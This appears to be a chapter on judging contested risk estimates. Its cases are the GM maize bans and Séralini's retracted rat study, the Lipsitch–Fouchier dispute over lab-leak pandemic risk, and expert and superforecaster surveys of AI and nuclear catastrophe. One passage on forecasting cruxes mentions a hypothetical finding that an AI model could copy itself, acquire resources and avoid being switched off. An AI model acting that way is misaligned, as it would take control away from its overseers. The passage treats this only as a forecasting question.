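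In France, the chairman of an advisory committee announced in January 2008 that it had "serious doubts" about MON810. Most of the committee's scientists objected that their report had said no such thing, but the government went ahead with a ban. France's highest administrative court annulled the ban in 2011 and its replacement in 2013, and the government introduced a third in 2014. The government banned the crop again after each annulment, so the evidence it gave was probably not its main reason for the ban.

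### Séralini's rats

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues published a two-year study of rats in the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. They tested a different Monsanto maize, NK603, which survives spraying with the weedkiller Roundup. Some rats ate the maize and others drank water containing Roundup. The team reported that females in the treated groups died two to three times as often as those in the control group, and published photographs of rats with very large tumours.

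Campaigners against GM food welcomed Séralini's study. France's prime minister said he would seek a Europe-wide ban if the results were confirmed, and the government asked its food safety agency to examine them. Russia suspended imports of NK603, and Kenya banned imports of all GM food that November. Early news coverage contained little criticism, because Séralini's team had given advance copies only to journalists who promised not to show them to other scientists.

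The journal's reviewers approved the study after about four months, but outside scientists began listing its faults the day it came out. EFSA published its first critical review within about two weeks. The team used a strain of rat that often develops tumours with age, and divided 200 animals into single-sex groups of only ten. For each sex, it compared all nine treated groups with a single control group.

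If 40% of the female rats would have died by a certain point whatever they ate, a control group of ten would still lose two or fewer about one time in six. All nine treatments would then tend to look harmful, because every treated group would be compared with the same control group with unusually few deaths. Guidelines for cancer studies recommend at least 50 animals of each sex per group. A control group of 50 would have a death rate that low (ten deaths or fewer) only about one time in 450.

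These criticisms were sound, and anyone could check them without knowing the result. But critics may not have searched every study equally hard. Séralini's defenders pointed out that regulators had accepted Monsanto's rat study of NK603, which used the same strain, took blood samples from only ten animals of each sex per group and lasted 90 days. Small groups are a bigger problem in a two-year cancer study, because old rats develop many tumours anyway, but a 90-day study can't detect a slow effect. The French food safety agency rejected Séralini's conclusions but called for publicly funded research on long-term effects. EFSA made Monsanto's data on NK603 public only in January 2013, after the dispute had begun.

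The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor had found no evidence of fraud but considered the results inconclusive. Séralini's supporters blamed pressure from Monsanto, and company documents released in later American lawsuits showed that its staff had encouraged scientists to write to the journal. These letters are therefore poor evidence of how widely the profession shared their view, but criticism of the number of rats in the study can be checked regardless of who made it. Séralini had interests of his own, since a book and a film about his research came out in the same month as the paper. Another journal republished the study in 2014.

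Three publicly funded projects later tested the genetically modified maize independently. One EU project fed NK603 to rats for two years, with 50 rats of each sex per group in the cancer study. Another fed them MON810 for up to a year, and a French project tested both kinds of maize for six months. None found harm from the maize. All three used a different strain of rat from Séralini's, and none tested Roundup in drinking water, so they didn't repeat every part of his experiment. But they are much stronger evidence about the maize than his study was.

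### Refusing a risk that one believes is small

A person can believe EFSA's estimate and still refuse GM food. Gaskell, Allum, Wagner and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, question the common view that opponents have simply misjudged the risk. They point out that reassuring people through trusted sources assumes that the benefits are obvious. A shopper who puts the chance of harm at one in a million has no reason to accept even that risk if the product offers nothing in return. Most of the food and biotechnology specialists in Scholderer's workshops conceded that the GM foods then available offered consumers little except possibly a lower price. Mallinson found that people were also less likely to accept GM food if they regarded food as sacred.

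Until 2015, governments with objections like these had to present them as evidence of danger to ban an approved crop. This gave them a reason to welcome any study that reported harm, whatever its quality. That year the EU changed the law to let member states ban cultivation on other grounds, such as land use or economic effects on farmers. During a transitional period, a government could prohibit a crop in its territory without giving a reason, provided the company that made it did not object. Seventeen countries and four regions used this procedure, and Monsanto did not object.

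The speed of this response suggests that many governments had wanted to keep the crops out whatever EFSA said about safety. It doesn't show that they believed EFSA, since a government that still thought MON810 was dangerous could use the same procedure. Countries that banned MON810 continued to import large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, but this doesn't settle whether they believed EFSA either, because a government may reasonably think a crop is safe to eat and still worry about its effects on insects in the field.

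Kenya's government lifted its ban on GM food in October 2022, during a severe drought. The long-term rat studies had been published several years earlier, but the government justified its decision mainly by the need for food.

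## The risk of a pandemic from laboratory-made influenza viruses

No experiment can measure how often an altered influenza virus would escape from a laboratory and cause a pandemic, so anyone who wants a figure has to calculate one. Two sides in a dispute over influenza research calculated the risk from the same American accident records. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, put the chance of a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did the work. The next month Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, calculated that his own laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

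### The ferret experiments

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study human influenza. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, he told a reporter that year that he had created "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The natural virus had killed about 60% of people with known infections but didn't spread easily between people. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison did similar research. Supporters said the work would help scientists recognize dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared that an accident could start the kind of pandemic it was meant to prevent. Such work is called *gain-of-function* research, though people disagree about which experiments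 the term covers.

### Two calculations from one set of records

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, of a research centre on health security, multiplied small probabilities, as the Reactor Safety Study had done. They started from government reports of accidents with dangerous pathogens and toxins in American laboratories between 2004 and 2010. Four people had caught infections in biosafety level 3 laboratories, which have the second-highest level of containment, and the reports covered 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 2 infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. From models of how influenza spreads, Lipsitch and Inglesby took a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak. The chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year is then between

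$$\frac{4}{2044}\times 0.05\approx 0.0001 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{4}{2044}\times 0.6\approx 0.0012$$

which they gave as 0.01% to 0.1%. A second set of records, from one government institute, gave a higher rate of three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time worker-years.

The paper's estimate of deaths assumes that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1 to 60% of those infected. The paper gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, although these inputs multiply to about 17 million to 1.6 billion. After accounting for the probability of a pandemic, it estimates an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

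They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it could be too high or too low. Most of this work takes place under stricter conditions than level 3 requires, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, so the infection rate at level 3 must have been higher than their figure.

Fouchier objected that an average from past accidents did not reflect the precautions in his laboratory. He also noted that none of the recorded infections involved a virus. He calculated the risk per person instead of per laboratory, then reduced it for each precaution in turn. The table shows how far each step lowers his estimate below Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

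| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Divides the risk by | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than one viral infection, instead of four of any kind | 4 | Measured, but from a record of zero |
| Ten people with access, instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | Measured |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 | Borrowed from studies of the general population |
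| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Borrowed from studies of other influenza infections |
| **All steps affecting infection** | **about 2,000** | |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumed, with reference to earlier studies |
| Quarantine leaves at most one contact, instead of about 100 | 100 | Usual number of contacts borrowed, success of quarantine assumed |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic influenza | 2 | Assumed, after comparisons in ferrets |
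| **All steps affecting onward spread** | **20,000** | |

Fouchier concluded that his laboratory would have less than one infection in a million years, and that the chance of an infection spreading further would be at most 3 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives one outbreak in 33 billion years, which he compared with the planet's age of 5 billion years.

The four assumed factors multiply to 200,000. Without them, Fouchier's highest estimate would be about one outbreak in 170,000 years, and the two sides' estimates would differ by a factor of only about 200. He wrote that the size of the gain from better equipment and training was unknown and that he assumed it was at least tenfold.

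### What a record of no infections can prove

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby first objected to how Fouchier had interpreted the absence of viral infections. He had reasoned that no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years meant a rate below one in 2,044. But if the rate were exactly one in 2,044, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no infections in that many laboratory-years, so the true rate could easily be higher.

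Statisticians use the *rule of three* in such cases. If the chance of an infection is *p* per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* laboratory-years is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

If the infection rate is *p* per laboratory-year, the probability of seeing no infections in *n* laboratory-years falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A record of no infections therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/*n*. (By the same rule, 300 reactor-years without a meltdown rule out only rates above one per 100 reactor-years.) For 2,044 laboratory-years the limit is about 0.15% per year, only a quarter below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used.

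Even that limit is too low, because many of the 2,044 laboratory-years came from laboratories that worked on bacteria or at other safety levels. If only 500 of those laboratory-years involved viruses at level 3, the limit would be 0.6%. Fouchier acknowledged that the records didn't separate the safety levels, but used the full total. Lipsitch and Inglesby had also used the full total, but in their calculation it made the risk look smaller than it was, so they could fairly describe 0.2% as a minimum.

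They also knew of no evidence that laboratories working on viruses have fewer accidents than those working on bacteria. Workers had caught viruses in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom, and laboratories often fail to report infections. In his first letter, Fouchier responded to the general worry about escapes by saying that more than a century of influenza research had produced no recorded release. Some scientists think an influenza epidemic in 1977 began with a laboratory accident. Fouchier said nobody knew what had happened, and that influenza research at the time took place with little containment.

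### Precautions that fail together

Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that the estimate should make some allowance for a laboratory's extra precautions, but called the factor of ten "arbitrary". They also said Fouchier had counted some of the benefits twice. Staff in many of the laboratories in the accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the historical infection rate partly reflected that protection. Fouchier had then lowered that rate further to account for vaccines and drugs.

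They preferred to assume that an infected worker would shed 5 to 8 times less virus, rather than 100 times less. Clinical data suggested that antiviral drugs reduced infectiousness about fivefold and that a well-matched vaccine might reduce it a further 1.7-fold.

Their most damaging objection was that quarantine and drugs work only if somebody notices the exposure. A published simulation estimated the chance of missing an infection at roughly 5 to 15%. A worker whose infection is missed goes home as usual and takes no drugs, so even perfect quarantine couldn't reduce onward spread by more than a factor of about 7 to 20. Fouchier multiplied the benefits of the precautions as if they were independent, but one unnoticed exposure would make several of them fail, just as the careless technician disabled both pumps.

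Accidents can also happen outside the laboratory where staff took the precautions. In three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a US government health agency, staff moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they thought it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. Vaccinating the staff of the original laboratory does not protect people in the laboratory that receives the material.

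Fouchier's argument that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread less well in people also cast doubt on whether the experiments could help predict which viruses might spread among people, as they were supposed to. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that a quarter of the viruses that spread among ferrets were also dangerous to people. This would reduce the risk only fourfold, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false. Fouchier had already answered this kind of criticism by comparing ferrets to the mice that immunologists use to study basic questions before checking the results in people. That comparison supports doing the experiments as basic science, but not using them to warn of dangerous viruses.

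Finally, the calculation might be wrong. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited an argument by Toby Ord and colleagues that when a calculated risk is tiny, the chance of an error in the calculation may matter more than the result. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's method is badly mistaken and that the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, one in 10,000 per year. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in 10 million per year, over 3,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate. A reader would need to be almost certain that the method was sound to believe a figure like one in 33 billion.

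### Klotz on expected deaths

Lynn Klotz, a physical biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argued that even Fouchier's infection rate was too high. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, objected to expressing risk as a waiting time, since "once in a million years" doesn't tell a reader how likely an infection is within any particular period. If each of *n* laboratories has a chance *P* of an infection every year, the chance of at least one infection in *y* years is

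$$E=1-(1-P)^{ny}$$

With *P* at one in a million, a single laboratory has a 63% chance of at least one infection in a million years. Thirty laboratories working for ten years have a 0.03% chance. Klotz assumed that an infection had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. This came to 4,200 expected deaths over the ten years, or 14 per laboratory per year. He said that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

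In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier answered that little more than a handful of laboratories did this work, all with rigorous precautions, and that Klotz hadn't justified his 10% figure. He also thought 140 million deaths was far too high an estimate, judging by past pandemics. He misread the million-year example as a forecast of how long his research would last, so he replied that he hoped to finish sooner.

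The number of laboratories has almost no effect on Klotz's estimate of 14 expected deaths, because he multiplied by it and then divided by it again. However, replacing his 10% chance of onward spread with Fouchier's figure of about one in 100,000 reduces the estimate to 0.0014. Klotz and Fouchier therefore disagreed mainly about whether vaccines, drugs and quarantine would stop an infected worker from infecting others, and neither had direct evidence from an accident with such a virus.

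Fouchier conceded in the same letter that the factor of ten needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses in these experiments, and that safety measures couldn't prevent someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory.

### What the authors stood to gain

Fouchier had the clearest vested interest. He disclosed that he worked in the field, received research funding from the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and was an inventor on a related patent. His description of the virus also changed with his circumstances. In 2011 the virus's danger made his discovery important, but in 2015 he needed to show that the research was safe enough to continue. He may also have learned more by then, since he cited experiments in which the altered viruses spread less efficiently than ordinary human influenza.

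His critics weren't neutral either. Lipsitch and Inglesby had publicly supported a moratorium and argued that the money might do more good elsewhere in influenza research and public health. Lipsitch also had NIH funding. Klotz worked for an arms control non-profit and had opposed the experiments since 2012. Lipsitch and Inglesby said that people without a personal stake should direct any official assessment, which would have ruled out everyone in the exchange.

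Under the source model, Fouchier's concessions deserve more weight than his reassurances, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's list of reasons they might have overstated the risk deserves more weight than their main estimate. But a reader can learn even more by examining the factors. Someone who trusts neither side can still see that no data support the factor of ten, and can check the rule of three with a calculator.

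Rozell, who is not a virologist, reviewed the exchange in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015) and doubted that another calculation would settle it. The two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. Fouchier thought the CDC incidents were irrelevant to his estimate because nobody had caught an infection, while his critics took them as evidence that safety procedures fail even in good laboratories. The two sides also disagreed about the benefits of the experiments. Both accepted that scientists couldn't yet predict a virus's behaviour from its genes, but critics concluded that the experiments had little practical use, while supporters concluded that more were needed.

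Rozell thought that an official assessment could at least get people to use the same units, since some estimates were per laboratory and others per worker. He also agreed with Fouchier that expected deaths could be misleading. A 0.1% chance of 999 deaths and a 99.9% chance of one death give the same expected number of deaths, but few people would consider the risks equal. At a meeting in December 2014, a month before his own estimate of 33 billion years appeared, Fouchier had said of Lipsitch's figures, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense".

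Rozell's preferred solution was to redesign the experiments, for example by using less dangerous viruses, so that the probability of an accident mattered less. Even Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the Wisconsin research, had agreed that some of the work could be done with safer methods.

### The funding pause and the Gryphon report

The US government stopped new funding for such experiments in October 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories. The pause applied to work that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. About 18 NIH projects may have met that description.

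Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate can't have caused the pause, because they published it in December, after the pause had begun. Klotz had estimated in 2012 perhaps a 50% chance of an escape from a high-containment laboratory within five and a half years, but the government didn't stop funding until the lapses two years later. Officials seem to have responded more to accidents they could see than to a calculated probability. That wasn't unreasonable, since the lapses were also evidence that laboratories were less careful than people had assumed.

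The NIH then hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits. CIDRAP's news report *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* put the contract at $1.1 million. Gryphon had less obvious reason than the scientists to prefer one answer, although its client funded the research. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) told the government's biosecurity advisers that his team had measured how much altering a virus changed the risk compared with research on natural viruses. This comparison, like one between two reactor valves, cancels much of the uncertainty about how careful the laboratory is.

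Gryphon was much less confident about the absolute risk. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes the draft as saying that the team knew of no infections in about 100 influenza and coronavirus laboratories. According to the draft, if three had happened unnoticed over 20 years, a pandemic might occur once every 750 to 5,000 years. Three is also the upper limit that the rule of three gives when no events have been recorded, though the team may not have chosen the number for that reason.

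Klotz thought that such long intervals made the research sound safer than it was. Using mostly Gryphon's figures, he calculated that a laboratory working on altered bird flu would cause a pandemic once in about 5.6 million years, a figure that someone who favoured the research could have quoted on its own. He multiplied the yearly probability by 90 million deaths, got 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory per year, and called for a ban.

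Rocco Casagrande, who led Gryphon's study, later regretted that it ran to more than 1,000 pages. He told Undark that readers could take whatever they liked from it to make their case, and wondered whether two pages would have worked better. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk specialist who advised on the process, thought the team had done a conscientious job but called the report "essentially unauditable". Lewis's group had made a similar complaint about the Reactor Safety Study.

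The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, drew on the report for its recommendations in May 2016. When its members discussed the draft that January, NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016) listed questions about which studies were most worrying and whether Gryphon's assumptions were sound. None concerned how high a probability would be too high. Without such a limit, no estimate could settle whether an experiment should go ahead.

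In 2017 the NIH resumed funding under new rules that required health department officials to review the risks and benefits of each proposal. They did this in private, although the advisory board and the Obama White House had recommended more openness. Rozell told Undark that the new process was not very different from the old one, and wondered whether the assessment had been a "fig leaf" for a decision already made. Gryphon's comparisons may still have affected which experiments officials worried about, but because the reviews were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had ever changed a decision because of an estimate.

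### The policies of 2024 to 2026

A 2024 policy covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and other research that people could misuse. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The White House missed its deadline for the replacement. Reason (2025), an American magazine, quoted a former NIH adviser who saw no practical reason for the delay.

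The White House finally approved the replacement on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. Under its main test, as summarized in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the government may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Researchers whose work only might lead to such an outcome must assess its risks and benefits, plan how to reduce the risks and submit the work to an independent review body.

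These tests are stated in words, without probabilities. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's page on the policy, describes the prohibited work as posing the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits". In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of the experiments, reads the policy as prohibiting work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, it would hardly matter which side had the accident rate right, because the purpose of the experiments was to make a virus more transmissible. Fouchier could still argue that the virus would do little harm in people, but his use of sealed cabinets wouldn't help his case much.

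Some specialists object to the policy itself. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports concerns that it will weaken preparation for future outbreaks. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from an American research institute, asks agencies to adopt objective criteria for what counts as dangerous. Without such criteria, two reviewers could disagree about the meaning of "substantial" as much as Samet's captains disagreed about "C3".

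The policy was not yet fully in force in early October 2026. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the government had 90 days to create the review body and 120 days to publish detailed guidance, making the deadlines late October and late November. Projects that the NIH had already flagged as possibly dangerous remained paused until then. The policy also covers only some research. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety, and that federal policies generally don't apply to privately funded work.

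None of the main decisions since 2014 appears to have depended on whether the risk was closer to Lipsitch's figure or Fouchier's. Better records could still narrow the gap between the two estimates. In August 2026 the NIH (2026) proposed that institutions it funds report every confirmed or potential laboratory infection, and every incident at the two highest safety levels, whether or not the pathogen was genetically modified. Its existing rules cover only genetic research. The proposal was open for comment until 19 October. To calculate a rate from the new reports, analysts would also need the number of hours worked at each safety level, which the records from 2004 to 2010 didn't include.

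## Forecasts of catastrophe from experts and superforecasters

Both sides in the influenza dispute could start from the same accident records. Nobody has comparable records for a catastrophe caused by AI, so most estimates of that risk are people's judgements. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, collected judgements from specialists and from *superforecasters*, generalists selected for their accuracy on short-term questions. Readers had good reason to take both groups seriously, but the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'.

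### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, described the method in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their answers. Next, the institute merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants voted on which teammates had written the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash.

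A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
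| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, by 2100 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |

The expert figures for AI come from about 30 people and those for nuclear catastrophe from only 12. The institute asked about pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament, because its funders worried that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas. In that survey, the superforecasters' median estimates were 0.8% for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 and 1% for one from a natural pathogen.

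In 2022 the institute had no way to check forecasts about 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer they came. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that people with high scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. The score also measures how well someone predicts other participants' answers rather than how well they estimate the risk. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high estimate would probably score badly even if the estimate was right.

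*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's forecasts in four months of discussion. The participants were not necessarily stubborn, because an AI expert who had often heard the case for optimism would learn little from hearing it again. However, anyone who thought the other group was equally well placed to judge should have moved towards its figures, so most participants presumably thought it was less well placed.

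The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about what it would do. The experts' median date for advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2 to 3% chance.

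Both groups also gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when asked, in the survey after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these dangers. An official choosing only where the next grant should go might therefore not need to decide which group to believe.

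### Sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed more sharply. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Karger gave the figures as 25% and 0.1% and put the initial gap at about 25 percentage points, so each side may have moved slightly towards the other.

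The participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thought that by the end they understood one another's arguments. The researchers also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They wanted questions that events would settle by 2030, so that people could learn who was right without waiting until 2100. Even the best of these could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

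One crux was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models, would conclude by 2030 that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Both groups said that this would worry them more. The sceptics' estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave the event only about a 1% chance. If their forecasts are consistent, today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later:

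$$0.01\times 1\% + 0.99\times 0.091\% \approx 0.1\%$$

If METR reached no such conclusion, the sceptics' estimate would fall only from 0.1% to about 0.09%. They agreed with the concerned group about what would be frightening, but they were almost certain that they would learn nothing from the answer. Another crux for the concerned group was a war between major powers lasting at least a year, perhaps because such a war might lead governments to invest heavily in AI.

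The two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close over longer periods. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important kinds of work. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included the loss of half the world's population as well as extinction, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the risk figures for 2100. Still, the sceptics evidently didn't think people would keep AI safe indefinitely. They expected the danger to come later, which is a reason to be less hurried about precautions but not to dismiss them.

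### Nuclear experts and superforecasters

Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters in a larger study of nuclear war. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. A sample of the American public gave 10%.

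The superforecasters' 1% chance of nuclear weapons killing 10 million people by 2045 is hard to reconcile with their median forecast in the tournament, which was a 1.8% chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. If that risk is the same every year, it comes to about 1.3% between late 2024 and 2045. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the superforecasters should have given the smaller disaster a higher probability, but they gave it a lower one. The two samples may have contained different people, and opinions may have changed in two years. Even so, the inconsistency suggests that a difference between 1% and 2% in such forecasts means little. The experts' two answers were consistent, since the same calculation gives 2.4% for the larger disaster, which is below their estimate for the smaller one.

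Past surveys can't settle whether experts or superforecasters are better at forecasting catastrophes. In 2005, 79 security specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and so an 80% chance of no attack, which is what happened. A forecaster who had given a 4% chance of an attack would have given a 96% chance of none, so the likelihood ratio in that forecaster's favour is only 1.2.

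Experts and superforecasters agreed much more about remedies than about the size of the risk. The median expert thought that six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would reduce it by 42%. As with the reactor valves, it was easier to agree on a comparison than on a total. However, halving the experts' 5% risk prevents about six times as much risk as taking 42% off the superforecasters' 1%, so the groups could still disagree about how much to spend.

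### Why Clancy preferred the superforecasters

Before reading the tournament's results, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, would have favoured the superforecasters because of their training in judging probabilities. When she saw that some of the superforecasters' estimates were lower than hers, she wanted to give the experts more weight, which she called "very strange and yucky". Some loss of trust was reasonable, as it was for the sceptical minister, but she could easily have counted the same surprise twice, so she was right to be suspicious of herself.

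Karger made a case for each group. Superforecasters have a good record, but it comes from ordinary political and economic questions over a year or two. Experts know more about a fast-changing technology, but many chose their field because they were worried about that technology. Karger also warned that the truth might lie outside the range of both groups' answers.

The economist Matt Clancy had to choose between the forecasts of experts and superforecasters when he weighed the benefits of scientific progress against the danger that it would help someone engineer a pandemic. His results depended heavily on which forecasts he used, as Rodriguez and Harris mention. He preferred the superforecasters, partly because people who worried about one catastrophe also tended to worry about unrelated ones, which suggests that their forecasts reflected general pessimism as well as knowledge of pandemics.

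This inference is reasonable in the source model, where a warning from someone who would call any danger high is weak evidence. But the same correlation means that people who were calm about one danger tended to be calm about the others, so their reassurance is weak evidence too. The correlation shows that temperament or outlook affects forecasts, but not whose outlook is more accurate.

Forecasts of different dangers may also be correlated because the dangers have something in common. A person who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has reason to worry more about pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and might be right. Karger thought beliefs about how fragile the world is could explain the correlation.

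Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same figure for the risk of extinction from asteroids and other natural dangers, which counts against the idea that experts exaggerate every danger. It doesn't rule out Clancy's suspicion, because the long record of asteroid impacts limits how much temperament can affect these forecasts. A better test would use forecasts of smaller disasters caused by people, which happen often enough for researchers to check the forecasts.

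### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on experts' or superforecasters' figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask whether anyone would take them seriously if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Readers would ask for their evidence, because stating a probability doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to believe it.

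Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability estimate. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory. Scientists can work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the physics and from thousands of smaller impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and government. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which others can accept only if the forecaster has a good record.

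Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could tell from a forecaster's track record whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answered different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the other forecaster was more accurate.

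Comparing two forecasters takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions are then enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. Larger exaggerations are even easier to detect. By the rule of three, if someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happens, there is reason to doubt their estimates.

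Researchers could therefore test forecasters on rare events, but they would also have to show that people who are good at judging the risk of a dam failure, for example, are good at judging the risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that forecasting skill may not carry over to something so different, just as a good record on elections would not make a forecast about aliens believable.

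Karger replies that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. For example, a safety rule might cost $80 billion a year and cut by a tenth the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people. A government that would pay $1 million to save a life should adopt the rule only if that chance is above 0.1%. Whatever it decides, it will be acting as if the chance is above or below that figure. Spread evenly to 2100, the tournament's medians come to about 0.16% a year for the AI experts and 0.03% for the superforecasters, so the government should adopt the rule if it believes the experts but not if it believes the superforecasters.

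Stating a number also prevents misunderstanding. Williams and colleagues write that in 1961 American military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success but described this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took that to mean success was more likely than not.

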